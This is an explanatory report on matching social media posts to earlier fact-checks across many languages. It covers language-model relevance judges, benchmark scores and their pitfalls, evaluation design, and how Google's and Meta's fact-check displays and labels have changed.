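A language model can read the query and each candidate together and answer yes or no. To test how well this works, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, built AMC-16K, a dataset of 16,000 pairs of posts and candidate fact-checks found by an embedding search. Half of the pairs have both texts in the same language, covering 20 languages, and the other half cover 20 combinations of two languages.

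Six members of the research team labelled the pairs. They counted a fact-check as relevant if the post implied the fact-checked claim and the fact-check could help to verify the post. They judged 16% of the pairs relevant. The share was 38.5% for English posts with English fact-checks, 9.5% for Burmese posts with Burmese fact-checks, and 0.5%, or two pairs in 400, for Burmese posts with Malay fact-checks. Agreement among the annotators was about 0.6 on a version of kappa for several raters. If people who share written guidelines disagree this often, no program can score close to 100% against their labels.

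A model that always answered "no" would be right for 84% of the pairs, so the researchers used macro F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Always answering "no" would give a macro F1 of about 46%, while the best of the seven models scored just over 80%. Scores were about 4.5% lower on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages.

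The researchers read 420 of the models' mistakes, and in about 65% of them the model had accepted a fact-check because it was on the same topic. This happened often with COVID-19 and vaccines, and when both texts attributed a statement to the same person. Part of the difficulty is that the models were given the fact-checked claim without the article, so they could compare two sentences but not check whether the old evidence would settle the new claim. A judge in a working system should read the article too.

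The wording of the instruction also affects what counts as a match. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) used language models to write the instructions. Under one of these, the model must judge whether two statements describe the same "event, topic, situation, or issue", which encourages the most common error in AMC-16K. Another covers negation by listing contradictory information as an example of a non-match. It is better to put the practical test in the instruction, so that the model judges whether the article's evidence would settle the new claim.

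A system that uses a model's confidence still needs a threshold. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues looked for the probability of "yes" at which each model best separated relevant pairs from irrelevant ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best threshold was 0.87 when the instruction explained the task and 0.08 when ten examples followed the explanation. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when they were wrong. The researchers' method gives equal weight to the error rates among relevant and irrelevant pairs, so it would set the threshold too low for a service where most queries have no match.

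### What filtering gains and loses

Using a language model to reject irrelevant candidates can improve search results considerably, but the gain depends on the model. When Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues used Qwen3 8B for this, the share of posts with the right claim in first place rose from 38.8% to 63.1%. Gemma3 12B raised it only to 42.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference, at 38.9%. The search had placed the right claim among the first 20 candidates for 88.5% of posts, so no filter of those candidates could exceed that figure.

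Filters also discard correct matches. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, had several models filter the 50 closest candidates for each of 1,000 posts in ten languages. Mistral Large removed 90.2% of the irrelevant candidates and lost 15.4% of the relevant ones. Qwen2.5 7B removed 93.2% of the irrelevant candidates but lost 43.9% of the relevant ones.

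If only one of the 50 candidates is right, Mistral Large will usually keep it, along with about five wrong ones. A fact-checker can manage a list that short, but it has far too many errors for automatic warning labels. The true ratio of right to wrong matches is probably somewhat better, because some of the candidates counted as "irrelevant" were correct matches that nobody had recorded.

### Results across 20 languages

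The models in the first AMC-16K study received their instructions in English. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues translated the instructions into the other 19 languages of the dataset, had proficient speakers check them, and tested six models, four of them newer than those in the first study. Translation improved results slightly in Germanic and Slavic languages and worsened them in several others. When the instructions didn't explain the task, switching from English to Burmese lowered the score of Qwen3 14B by 44 points. When they did, the loss was 10 points. English instructions that explain the task fully are therefore the safer choice for an operator who can't test each language.

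The researchers conclude that most models work best in English, but the setup with the highest average score, Qwen3 14B with English instructions and step-by-step reasoning, did better in some other languages. It scored 84.5% on English pairs, compared with 90.7% on Bulgarian, 90.0% on Malay and 89.7% on Arabic. Its lowest scores were 78.1% on Polish and 76.7% on Serbo-Croatian.

Some of this variation comes from the pairs themselves. Each language has only 400, with different topics and different shares of relevant fact-checks. In the earlier study, the differences between languages persisted even after the researchers translated everything into English. Performance drops more consistently when the post and fact-check are in different languages. The same model averaged 78.2% on those pairs, compared with 85.2% on pairs that shared a language.

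All the models in these studies are open models from 2024 and 2025. The best current models would probably score higher, but the ranking of languages may differ between models, so an operator has to repeat the test after every change of model.

### Verdicts that have gone out of date

A candidate fact-check can cover exactly the same sentence as a new claim and still give the wrong answer, because the facts may have changed since it was published. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) addresses this by giving each claim a reference time. With a reference time of January 2025, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is true if Alice held the job that month, no matter when someone checks the claim.

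Old verdicts can become wrong because prices, office-holders and unemployment rates change, or because scientific evidence improves, as it did for how long the coronavirus survives on metal. Some claims also depend on when they are made. "A storm will hit the city tomorrow" may be false in one year and true in the next. In the study of retrieval bias, one of the entries that most often came first begins "New Australian law passed in Parliament", where "new" depends on the date.

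It makes more sense to sort fact-checks when they enter the index than to give them all a fixed expiry date, because a verdict on a photograph from 2015 doesn't expire. Verdicts on past events can stay as they are. Verdicts on anything that can change should carry a note, and after some months the system should show them as "checked in March 2020" rather than simply as "False". The judge should also compare the dates of the query and the article and check whether anything in the evidence could have changed in between.

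Dates have to be stored in a separate field of the index. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues described a date range in words and used embedding search to find fact-checks from that range. On average, 2% of the results were the same as those from an ordinary date filter, compared with 32% for searches by named person, place or organisation.

### When nothing matches

When the system finds no match, the simplest response is to tell the user. In the worked example, the system returns no match for 865 of the 1,000 queries and is right for 855 of them, so an empty result is strong evidence that the index has nothing on the claim. The message should read "We found no fact-check of this claim", not "no problems found". The system can still offer a close candidate if the label makes clear that the article is about a different claim.

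The system can also pass the claim to a person, but few organisations could investigate 865 claims. The same matching software can help by grouping unanswered queries that make the same claim and counting them. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* recommends this count over the number of exact copies as a measure of how common a claim is. Fact-checkers often prefer claims that many people have already seen, since an article about an obscure rumour can draw attention to it.

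The remaining option is to verify the claim live, with software that searches the web for evidence. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) combines this with matching, so it can use related fact-checks from trusted organisations as well as new evidence. It gave the right verdict for 62.6% of the claims in the AVeriTeC test set, and Putta and colleagues attribute a 2.8% improvement to matching.

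Accuracy can be hard to interpret when most test claims have the same verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) used 100 AVeriTeC claims with the same mix of verdicts as the full dataset, and noted that a program answering "refuted" every time would score 66%. Claims taken from published fact-checks may also be easy because the answer is already online or in the model's training data, a problem Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2025) examine in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*. A system doesn't have this help with a claim that matches nothing in the index.

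Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their system on fresh claims instead. The system, RealTiCheck, works in four steps:

1. It searches the web for news about the claim.
2. It filters out unsuitable sources and irrelevant documents.
3. A language model judges whether each remaining document supports the claim.
4. If the share of supporting documents reaches a threshold, the system reports that the evidence supports the claim. Otherwise it reports that the evidence does not.

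On existing test sets, the system had a macro F1 of 0.81. Using only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, and using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%. Live verification, like matching, therefore depends heavily on judging whether a text is really about the claim.

For the main test, the researchers hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's. With a threshold of 75%, the system's precision for supported claims was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. With a threshold of 25%, it found more of the supported claims and had an F1 of 0.83. Where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the F1 was 0.87.

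These are good results for claims so new, but they measure how well the system recognises claims that the evidence supports. A "not supported" verdict is harder to use because it covers both false claims and true ones that no newspaper has reported yet, and in the first few hours the two can look the same. The sample is also small, and six days of news may not include the kind of event in which people most need quick answers, such as an election or an epidemic.

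A service that offers live verification should show its sources, the time of the search and that software reached the conclusion. It should also keep these conclusions out of the index of fact-checks. Otherwise the service could return a mistake from the first hours of a story as a match years later, and readers could take it for a fact-checker's published verdict.

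## Testing whether the search works

To test a search, developers need posts for which the right fact-check is already known. They usually use pairs of posts and fact-checks that fact-checkers have linked, such as those in MultiClaim. The developers hide the links, give the system each post as a query, and calculate success@10, the share of posts for which a correct fact-check appears in the top ten results.

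A system's score depends on whether researchers count posts or pairs of posts and fact-checks. Suppose a post is linked to two fact-checks and the system finds one. Pikuliak and colleagues counted pairs in MultiClaim, so they would record one success and one failure. Peng and colleagues, who ran the 2025 competition (SemEval-2025 Task 7), counted posts, so they would record a success. Both teams searched only the fact-checks in the post's language for same-language tests, and the fact-checks in all languages for crosslingual tests.

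Success@10 also ignores the order of the results. In the tests by Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, the better embedding model put a correct fact-check among the first ten for 83% of posts, but among the first three for only 63%. A service that shows three results should therefore report success@3. Mean reciprocal rank does take order into account. A post scores 1 if the right article comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and the scores are averaged over all posts.

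### Scores from 2023 and 2025

The table shows success@10 in the two main benchmarks. Only the competition's winner had any training on posts and fact-checks.

| Benchmark | System | Same language | Crosslingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiClaim, 2023 | GTR-T5-Large, on English translations | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MultiClaim, 2023 | BM25, on English translations | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| SemEval, 2025 | PINGAN AI, the winner | 0.96 | 0.86 |
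| SemEval, 2025 | Multilingual E5-Large, on original texts | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| SemEval, 2025 | GTR-T5-Large, on English translations | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SemEval, 2025 | BM25, on English translations | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The crosslingual scores of 0.56 and 0.86, from tests two years apart, cannot be compared directly because the tests differ too much. GTR-T5-Large was run on both, and its crosslingual score rose by 15 points while its same-language score fell by 10. Within the 2025 test, the winner beat the best ready-made model by about 10 points in the same-language track and 15 points in the crosslingual track, a large improvement. The winning team did not publish a paper on its system, so the best documented results are 0.94 from TIFIN India in the same-language track and 0.82 from RACAI in the crosslingual track.

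The crosslingual track is also only partly crosslingual. Of its 5,322 correct pairs, 1,923 (36%) have both texts in the same language. Peng and colleagues included these pairs deliberately, so that a system could not gain by ignoring every fact-check in the post's own language. Another 2,337 pairs (44%) are Hindi posts with English fact-checks. Only 90 pairs link two different languages other than English.

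Later results have not beaten the winner's. *Top Ten from Lakhs* (Debnath, Pal and Das, 2025) reported 0.88 when the post and fact-check shared a language and 0.74 across languages. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 languages and 283 language combinations. Its best score was 0.86 when the post and fact-check could be in any language, and 0.80 when they were always in different languages. This crosslingual test is stricter than the competition's because it has no same-language pairs, but its pool of fact-checks is much smaller. The 2026 CheckThat! competition (Struß and colleagues) has no claim-matching task, so it adds no newer scores.

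### Correct matches that count as errors

Benchmarks count a correct match as an error if nobody has recorded the link. Pikuliak and colleagues measured this problem using 87 posts. They collected the first ten results from each of six methods, which gave 3,390 different pairs of posts and fact-checks. Three researchers read every pair and accepted a match if at least two of them agreed. They found 719 correct pairs, of which the dataset listed only 96. In nearly half of the 719, the fact-check was in a language that was neither English nor the post's own, and the dataset contained almost no pairs of this kind.

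The next table shows what happened to the scores of the four methods that had no extra training.

| Method | Success@10, dataset's links | Success@10, hand check | Recall, dataset's links | Recall, hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5-Large, on translations | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| BM25, on translations | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Multilingual MPNet, on original texts | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
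| BM25, on original texts | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Success went up and recall went down because the dataset had left out some correct fact-checks. Suppose the index holds eight correct fact-checks for a post, but the dataset lists only one. If the system returns four of the other seven, the benchmark records a failure, although the user has four good results. If it returns the listed one and three of the others, the benchmark records 100% recall, although the system found only half of the correct fact-checks.

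Even the hand-checked recall is probably too high, because it leaves out correct fact-checks that neither the dataset nor any of the six methods found. To get an exact figure, someone would have to compare each of the 87 posts with all 205,751 fact-checks, which is almost 18 million pairs. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues considered this infeasible when they built AMC-16K.

Missing links can also change which method looks better. BM25 on original texts was nine points ahead of the multilingual MPNet model when judged by the dataset's links, but only one point ahead after the hand check. Some of the winner's remaining failures in the 2025 competition are probably correct matches that nobody had listed, so a gap of a point or two between the leading teams means little.

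### Larger pools are harder

Finding the right fact-check is easier in a smaller pool. In the 2025 competition, the Thai pool held 583 fact-checks and the English pool 145,287. Ten random picks would include a given fact-check 1.7% of the time in the Thai pool and 0.007% of the time in the English pool.

Ramponi and colleagues tested their models on a small pool of claims and on one about nine times larger. For posts and fact-checks in any language, the larger pool had 52,911 claims, and the best model's success@10 fell from 0.85 to 0.76 before any reranking. In the crosslingual test, BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, the best model on the small pool, fell from 0.76 to 0.58. The small-pool and large-pool tests also used different posts, so pool size may not explain the whole drop. The researchers left out every claim without a linked post, though a real index would include them, so even the larger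 pool was only about an eighth the size of *MultiClaim Dataset v2* (2025), which has 435,000 claims.

Pikuliak and colleagues isolated the effect of pool size better. For each of seven languages, they kept the same 100 pairs of claims and fact-checks and gradually added random fact-checks, increasing the pool from 100 to 2,100. As the pool grew, BM25 improved relative to the multilingual MPNet model, especially in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They concluded that MPNet was more likely to give irrelevant fact-checks a high score, and a larger pool contains more of them. They did not see this pattern with English translations.

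Finding the right fact-check is harder when many others resemble it. With GTR-T5-Large, success@10 was 0.72 for posts that mentioned the coronavirus and 0.83 for the rest. When the post and the fact-check were in different languages, the figures were 0.40 and 0.55. The scores for coronavirus posts were probably lower because thousands of similar fact-checks could fill the first ten places. The model's training data came from before the pandemic, so the new vocabulary could also explain the drop, but BM25, which only compares words, did worse on these posts too. The dataset probably exaggerates the drop because it leaves out many of the correct matches for rumours that many organisations checked.

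### Do unseen languages do worse?

The 2025 competition gave teams no training examples in Polish or Turkish and did not announce that the test would include these languages. Scores in the two languages were generally lower. Peng and colleagues concluded that generalising to unseen languages is still a big challenge, but the scores by language only weakly support this.

| Language | Fact-checks in the pool | Winner | E5-Large |
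|---|---|---|---|
| English | 145,287 | 0.916 | 0.818 |
| Portuguese | 32,598 | 0.926 | 0.808 |
| Spanish | 25,440 | 0.974 | 0.856 |
| Arabic | 21,153 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Turkish (unseen) | 12,536 | 0.948 | 0.878 |
| Polish (unseen) | 8,796 | 0.926 | 0.798 |
| German | 7,485 | 0.958 | 0.872 |
| French | 6,316 | 0.972 | 0.854 |
| Malay | 686 | 1.000 | 0.860 |
| Thai | 583 | 0.995 | 0.929 |

The winner scored the same on Polish as on Portuguese, and slightly higher than on English. The teams had thousands of training examples in both Portuguese and English, which also have the two largest pools. Each of the three scores is based on 500 posts and has a margin of error of a little over two points, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

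E5-Large is a useful comparison because it had no training on the competition's data in any language. It still scored lowest in Polish, which suggests that the Polish posts were harder to match. It scored above its average in Turkish. The winner's advantage over E5-Large was 13 points in Polish, the second largest for any language, and 7 points in Turkish, about the same as in Arabic and Thai, which did have training data. If missing training data were the main problem, the advantage should have been smallest in Polish and Turkish.

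Pool size doesn't fully explain the scores either, since Spanish and Arabic have larger pools than Polish and much higher scores. The winner removed a smaller share of E5-Large's errors in Polish (63%) and Turkish (57%) than in Spanish, Arabic or French (over 80%), so a lack of training data may have had some effect. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without Polish examples and test both versions on the same Polish posts.

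### Same-language bias

Some methods favour fact-checks in the post's own language, regardless of their subject. Pikuliak and colleagues call this same-language bias and measure it as the share of the first ten results that are in the post's language when the system searches all languages. The share was 69% for BM25 on original texts and between 13% and 20% for the embedding models.

This bias helps BM25 in a same-language test because it in effect ignores most of the pool. The researchers therefore restricted each same-language search to one language. The table compares BM25 and the multilingual MPNet model on original texts, with and without this restriction.

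| Fact-checks searched | How the score is averaged | MPNet | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's language | Each language counts equally | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| The post's language | Each pair counts equally | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| All languages | Each pair counts equally | 0.39 | 0.52 |

MPNet scores higher in the first row and BM25 in the other two, although the methods are the same in all three. BM25's average over languages is low partly because the software could not separate words in Thai and Burmese, which are written without spaces between words. A newsroom that works only in Spanish would learn more from the Spanish score than from any of these averages.

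Some preference for the post's language can be useful. The claim "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18" does not name a country, but if the original post is in Bengali, it is probably about Bangladesh. Among the embedding models, those with the most same-language bias also had the best crosslingual scores. A high share of same-language results is therefore a reason to check the crosslingual score separately, not proof that the score is poor.

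### Posts that depend on pictures, and posts of awkward length

In the sample of 100 MultiClaim pairs described earlier, 13 depended on an image or video. The hand check covered only the other 87, so GTR-T5-Large's success rate of 93% applies only to posts that make their claim in text. Its rate for the whole sample would be about 81% if it failed on all 13 remaining posts, and about 94% if it matched all of them through names or other clues.

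In the same-language test, posts that fact-checkers had rated as altered photos or videos scored 0.73, compared with 0.82 for posts rated as false information. Scores were highest for posts of around 500 characters, because very short posts contain little text to match and longer ones often contain material unrelated to the claim. An average score can therefore overstate how well the search works for a tipline that receives mostly screenshots and one-line questions.

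### Information that a new post would not have

A fact-checker may copy phrases from a post into the article about it, which would make that pair unusually easy to match. Pikuliak and colleagues tested for this by comparing posts that appeared before their fact-check with those that appeared afterwards. With GTR-T5-Large, success@10 was 80.02% in one group and 80.04% in the other, so copying probably had little effect on the average.

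A more obvious problem is that the competition's data included the labels fact-checkers attach to posts, such as "Partly false information". The system in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) added these labels to the text it searched with, which improved results in some languages. A post that nobody has checked has no such label, so any gain from the labels would disappear in real use.

### Queries that have no match

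Every test post in both benchmarks, and in *MultiClaim Dataset v2*, has at least one known match. The tests therefore don't penalize a system that always returns ten results, even if it would give a confident wrong answer to every query that has no matching fact-check. A success@10 of 0.96 doesn't show how often a system makes such errors.

Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues (2021) used a different test design in *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers*, with whole documents as input. Their system had to rank the sentences so that those an existing fact-check could verify came first, which requires separating them from sentences that have no match.

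Deleting the linked fact-check from the index may not be enough to create a test query without a match. The 87 posts in MultiClaim's hand check had about eight correct fact-checks each, so deleting one would usually leave several others. The system could then be penalized for returning a correct match.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured a similar error in question answering. They tested the assumption that a set of search results lacks the answer if it includes no document labelled as relevant. A language model judged that the answer was present in 28% of such result sets from the weakest of four search methods, and in 72% from the strongest. For example, when the question was why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search found a passage explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only to glucose, but that passage was not labelled as relevant.

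To check the judgements, the researchers gave the result sets to another language model and asked it to answer the questions. It answered 62% to 67% correctly when the first model had judged that the answer was in the results, 23% to 30% when the first model had not, and 1% when it was given no documents. The labels therefore become less reliable as the search improves, and a test of fact-check matching is likely to have the same problem. Only a person who has looked for a match can confidently say that a query has none.

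### A test to run before launch

The published scores are useful for choosing two or three systems to try. To find out whether one of them is good enough for a particular service, its operators need their own test, which could work like this:

1. Decide which errors matter and set limits for them before seeing any results. A platform might accept a wrong label on one post in a thousand, while a newsroom might accept four wrong results in every five.
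2. Collect about 400 recent queries from the people who will use the service. Take them at random, and keep the blurred screenshots, voice messages and questions that contain no claim.
3. Use the full index, and remove any label or link that a new query would not have.
4. Run each system and put its first five results for every query into one shuffled list, without the systems' names or scores.
5. Have two people judge whether each fact-check would settle the query, and a third decide where they disagree. They should mark opposite claims and outdated verdicts separately.
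6. For every query without a correct result, have someone search by hand, with different wording and in other languages. If they find nothing, record the query as having no match.
7. Choose the threshold using half of the queries, and calculate the final scores on the other half.

With two systems, step 4 produces at most 4,000 pairs. At 15 seconds per pair, each judge would need about 17 hours.

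The final report should include how often a correct fact-check appears among the results users will see, how often the system returned an answer for queries with no matching fact-check, and the share of all returned matches that were wrong. It should list these figures separately for each language and for text, images and audio, together with the number of fact-checks in each language.

A random sample may contain too few queries with a match to measure the success rate precisely. If only 60 of the 400 have one, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points, and using half of those 60 to set the threshold makes it wider. The operators can add more queries with known matches, but they should use these only to calculate the success rate, because including them in the other figures would make wrong matches look rarer than they will be in practice.

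Measuring rare errors requires a larger sample. If the system makes no false matches on 340 queries that have no fact-check, its true error rate could still be almost 0.9%, or up to 9,000 wrong labels per million posts on a platform. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the platform would need to test about 3,000 such queries without an error.

Operators should keep the judged queries and run them again whenever they change the model or the threshold, and every few months as the index grows. New fact-checks may match queries that had no match before, so someone has to repeat the search by hand for those queries.

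## Putting past fact-checks in front of people

A correct match is useful only if someone sees it in time. The table compares the main ways a past fact-check can reach a person.

| Route | User | What starts the search | Cost of a wrong match | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Fact Check Explorer and its API | Journalists, researchers, developers | A person or a program sends a query | Low if a person reads the list, higher if an app shows only the first result | Google kept both when it dropped fact-checks from ordinary search |
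| Full Fact's monitoring tools | Fact-checkers | New text or speech resembles a checked claim | A few seconds of reading | Google ended its funding in October 2025 |
| Tiplines, such as those that use Meedan's Check | Members of the public | Someone forwards a message | One person gets a wrong answer in private | Fact-checking organisations run their own |
| Labels on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Anyone who sees the post | A fact-checker rates a post and software finds copies | An accurate post gets a warning and fewer readers | Ended in the United States, continues elsewhere |
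| Live captions (Duke's Squash) | Viewers of a speech | A politician says something | Viewers see a wrong verdict with no time to check it | Never became a regular service |
| Chatbots | Anyone with a question | The question | The user may never open the original article | Some fact-checkers supply tagged articles to them |

The table doesn't include ordinary Google searches. Their results showed fact-check verdicts to far more people than the Explorer was built for, until Google stopped displaying them in 2025.

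### How Google dropped fact-checks from its search results

For about ten years, if a fact-check had ClaimReview tags, Google could show the claim, the verdict and the name of the fact-checking organisation under the link in its search results. Someone who searched for the rumour about sipping water could learn, without opening the article, that PolitiFact had rated it False.

On 12 June 2025, Google announced that it was retiring some "lesser-used displays" to simplify its search results page (Google, 2025). PPC Land's *Google deprecates seven structured data types to simplify search results* lists the fact-check display as one of the seven being retired, along with those for estimated salaries and vehicle listings. Google said that people did not use these displays much and that they no longer added significant value. In September it also removed ClaimReview from Search Console, the service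 that shows site owners how their pages perform in search.

The fact-check display had still reached a large audience. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) quotes a 2019 Google figure of more than 11 million appearances a day across search results worldwide and Google News in five countries. Over six months of 2024, fact-checks appeared more than 120 million times to people in the EU, or about 660,000 times a day. The two figures cover different areas, so they don't show whether the audience grew or shrank. Both count every appearance on a screen, whether or not anyone read it.

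When the IFCN asked about the change, a Google spokesperson called it a "minor cleanup" that affected a very small percentage of results. According to Poynter (2025), the spokesperson added that the change did not alter search rankings and that Google's tests had found no effect on traffic to the pages.

The traffic finding does not show whether users lost anything. Traffic measures clicks on results, but the old display also informed people who read the verdict without clicking. To measure any such loss, Google would have had to test what searchers knew or believed after seeing each version of the page.

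Fact-checkers objected to the decision and to how Google made it. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish organisation Maldita complained that Google had neither informed nor consulted the people who supplied the fact-checks for free. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, feared that a fact-check would become "just another result", especially as Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers on its results pages, pushed good websites further down.

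Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a more sympathetic account by a former Google employee who had worked on ClaimReview. The author, quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, thought that language-model search had made the change inevitable in some ways, since Google no longer needed publishers to mark the claim and the rating. But Google had presented the display to the EU as part of its work against disinformation only a year earlier, and it announced no replacement.

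### What remains of Google's fact-check tools

Google told Indicator in June 2025 that it would keep maintaining Fact Check Explorer. Its documentation for the API, which lets other programs search the same collection, was still online in August 2026. Google's technical reference lists searches by both text and image. Developers can also use the API to receive new results for a query continuously, according to Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, so a newsroom could follow a rumour without repeating the search by hand.

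The evidence for the data feed is a little older, from September 2025. Google was then still telling publishers, three months after the withdrawal, that entries from its web form went to Data Commons and out through a public feed. Data Commons' *Fact Checks* offers a separate download of older records. Anyone building an index from either should check the date of the newest record, because a link can keep working after updates stop.

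Unlike ordinary search, the Explorer reaches only people who know it exists and suspect a claim enough to look it up. By default, it shows only results in the language of the user's browser, so someone with a Polish browser will miss an English fact-check unless they change the setting. Casual visitors may not think to do that, though journalists can learn to.

A wrong match in the Explorer does limited harm because users see a list of claims and can notice that one is about a different subject. An app built on the API removes that protection if it shows only the verdict from the first result, since users then see neither the claim that was checked nor the other results.

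### When the summary reverses the verdict

Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, better known as Tommy Robinson, organised a rally called "Unite the Kingdom" in London on 13 September 2025. He claimed that police had estimated the crowd at three million. Full Fact found that the police estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000.

Google sent many readers to that article, but the description under the link could be badly wrong. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) reports that a search for "crowd march size" showed text from deep within the page, which out of context suggested that the rally was about the Iraq war and that more than a million people had attended. Slightly different searches showed other parts of the article, some of them accurate.

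Full Fact then surveyed its recent fact-checks and found that in 10–15% of searches, the description explicitly suggested the opposite of the article's conclusion. Based on traffic to its own site, Full Fact estimated that this misinformed millions of people a year. The percentage is rough because the survey was small and covered one publisher, and the estimate of millions assumes that the same rate applies to all of Full Fact's traffic.

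In this case, Full Fact described text taken from its page rather than a summary written by a language model, although people often discuss the case alongside AI summaries. The mistake was in which text was selected. A fact-check has to repeat the false claim to refute it, so software that picks out a sentence about the search term can easily pick the claim itself.

A chatbot that paraphrases the article can make the same mistake and add others. It might merge the police estimate with the organiser's figure, turn "unproven" into "false", or leave out the date. A badly chosen excerpt sometimes looks odd enough to make a reader open the article, but a chatbot's answer usually reads smoothly. The user may also have asked a broad question and not know which claim the fact-checker examined.

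The safest design is to copy the claim and verdict from their fields in the index and keep any machine-written explanation separate. Full Fact puts the claim and its conclusion side by side at the top of each article and also adds ClaimReview tags, so Google had a correct short version. Glenn Kessler, who helped develop ClaimReview, hopes it will be useful for language models, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers already use the tags to guide chatbots. Tags can give a chatbot the right verdict, but its developers still have to make sure it reproduces that verdict accurately.

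### How Meta copies a label to other posts

Meta's fact-checking programme shows verdicts to people who have not asked for them. Outside the United States, partner organisations rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Software then searches for copies and adds the same notice to them, though posts rated Satire or True get no warning. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* (2024) describes how image matching is used to apply a label from any of the three apps to matching content on the other two.

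Meta's rule for copying a fact-check notice to another post is much stricter than a test of whether the old fact-check would settle the new claim. According to *How fact-checking works*, Meta copies notices only to content that is the same or almost exactly the same. It generally doesn't label a post that makes a similar claim, because a small change of wording might make the claim true.

Under that rule, a copy of the Facebook post that recommended drinking water every 15 minutes would get the label. A retyped version that said "every 20 minutes" probably would not, although the PolitiFact article refutes both. Meta accepts missing many matches so that it makes fewer wrong ones.

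The penalties make this caution reasonable. A False or Altered rating sharply reduces how many people see a post, and accounts that repeatedly share such posts can also stop being recommended and lose the ability to earn advertising money. A wrong match could therefore hide an accurate post as well as embarrass its author. Strict matching doesn't eliminate this risk. If software compared only the pictures, it could still apply a "false" label to a post that showed the photograph of Justin Trudeau at Diwali with a truthful caption.

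### What replaced Meta's programme in the United States

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its partnerships with American fact-checkers. Meta began testing the replacement, Community Notes, in March. The first public notes appeared and the American fact-checking programme ended three weeks later, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, people in the United States no longer see fact-check labels.

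In Community Notes, volunteers write notes of up to 500 characters about a post and must include a link to a source. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The note appears below the post and does not reduce the post's reach.

The matching also works differently from the old system. When software detects identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, it prompts contributors to judge whether the note belongs on those posts too. Meta's *Community Notes* says this is meant to keep notes off irrelevant posts. A mistake harms the author less than it did under the old system, but contributors need time to agree.

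A note can still bring an old fact-check to new readers if a contributor links to it. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, found that fact-checkers were among the sources contributors cited most. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, quotes the Board's warning that cutting support for fact-checkers would leave contributors with fewer reliable sources.

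Community Notes and fact-checkers cover different posts. Meta reports that notes label twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checkers did. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, also read the notes from the month before the 2026 midterm elections and found that they often gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

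### Meta's programme in the rest of the world

In April 2025, Meta had more than 90 fact-checking partners working in over 60 languages. In September 2026, it still ran the programme outside the United States but had begun preparing a replacement in part of Latin America.

On 9 September 2026, Meta invited people in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina, to become contributors. It left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. The public cannot see any notes during the test, and the 14 partner organisations in the region are continuing their work. Once Meta is confident that the notes work well, it intends to publish them and move away from fact-checkers, but it has given no date.

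The Oversight Board had advised on such an expansion in March, in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It found that notes could improve online discussion if they were numerous, fast and protected from manipulation. It also warned of risks under repressive governments, around some elections, and during crises and conflicts. In June, Meta agreed in its *Community Notes PAO* to implement part of this advice and to consider the Board's criteria for choosing countries.

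Fact-checkers think Meta already ignored those criteria when it chose the test countries. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the IFCN pointed to Nicaragua, which it said had abolished elections, and to disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador. Meta did not answer the criticism directly and told Engadget that nothing had changed in the fact-checking programme "at this time".

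Many of the critics have a financial interest in the programme, because Meta pays its partners. The Oversight Board, which has no such interest, similarly urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking (reported in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). EFCSN (2026) asked for a hybrid system in which volunteers add to the work of professionals.

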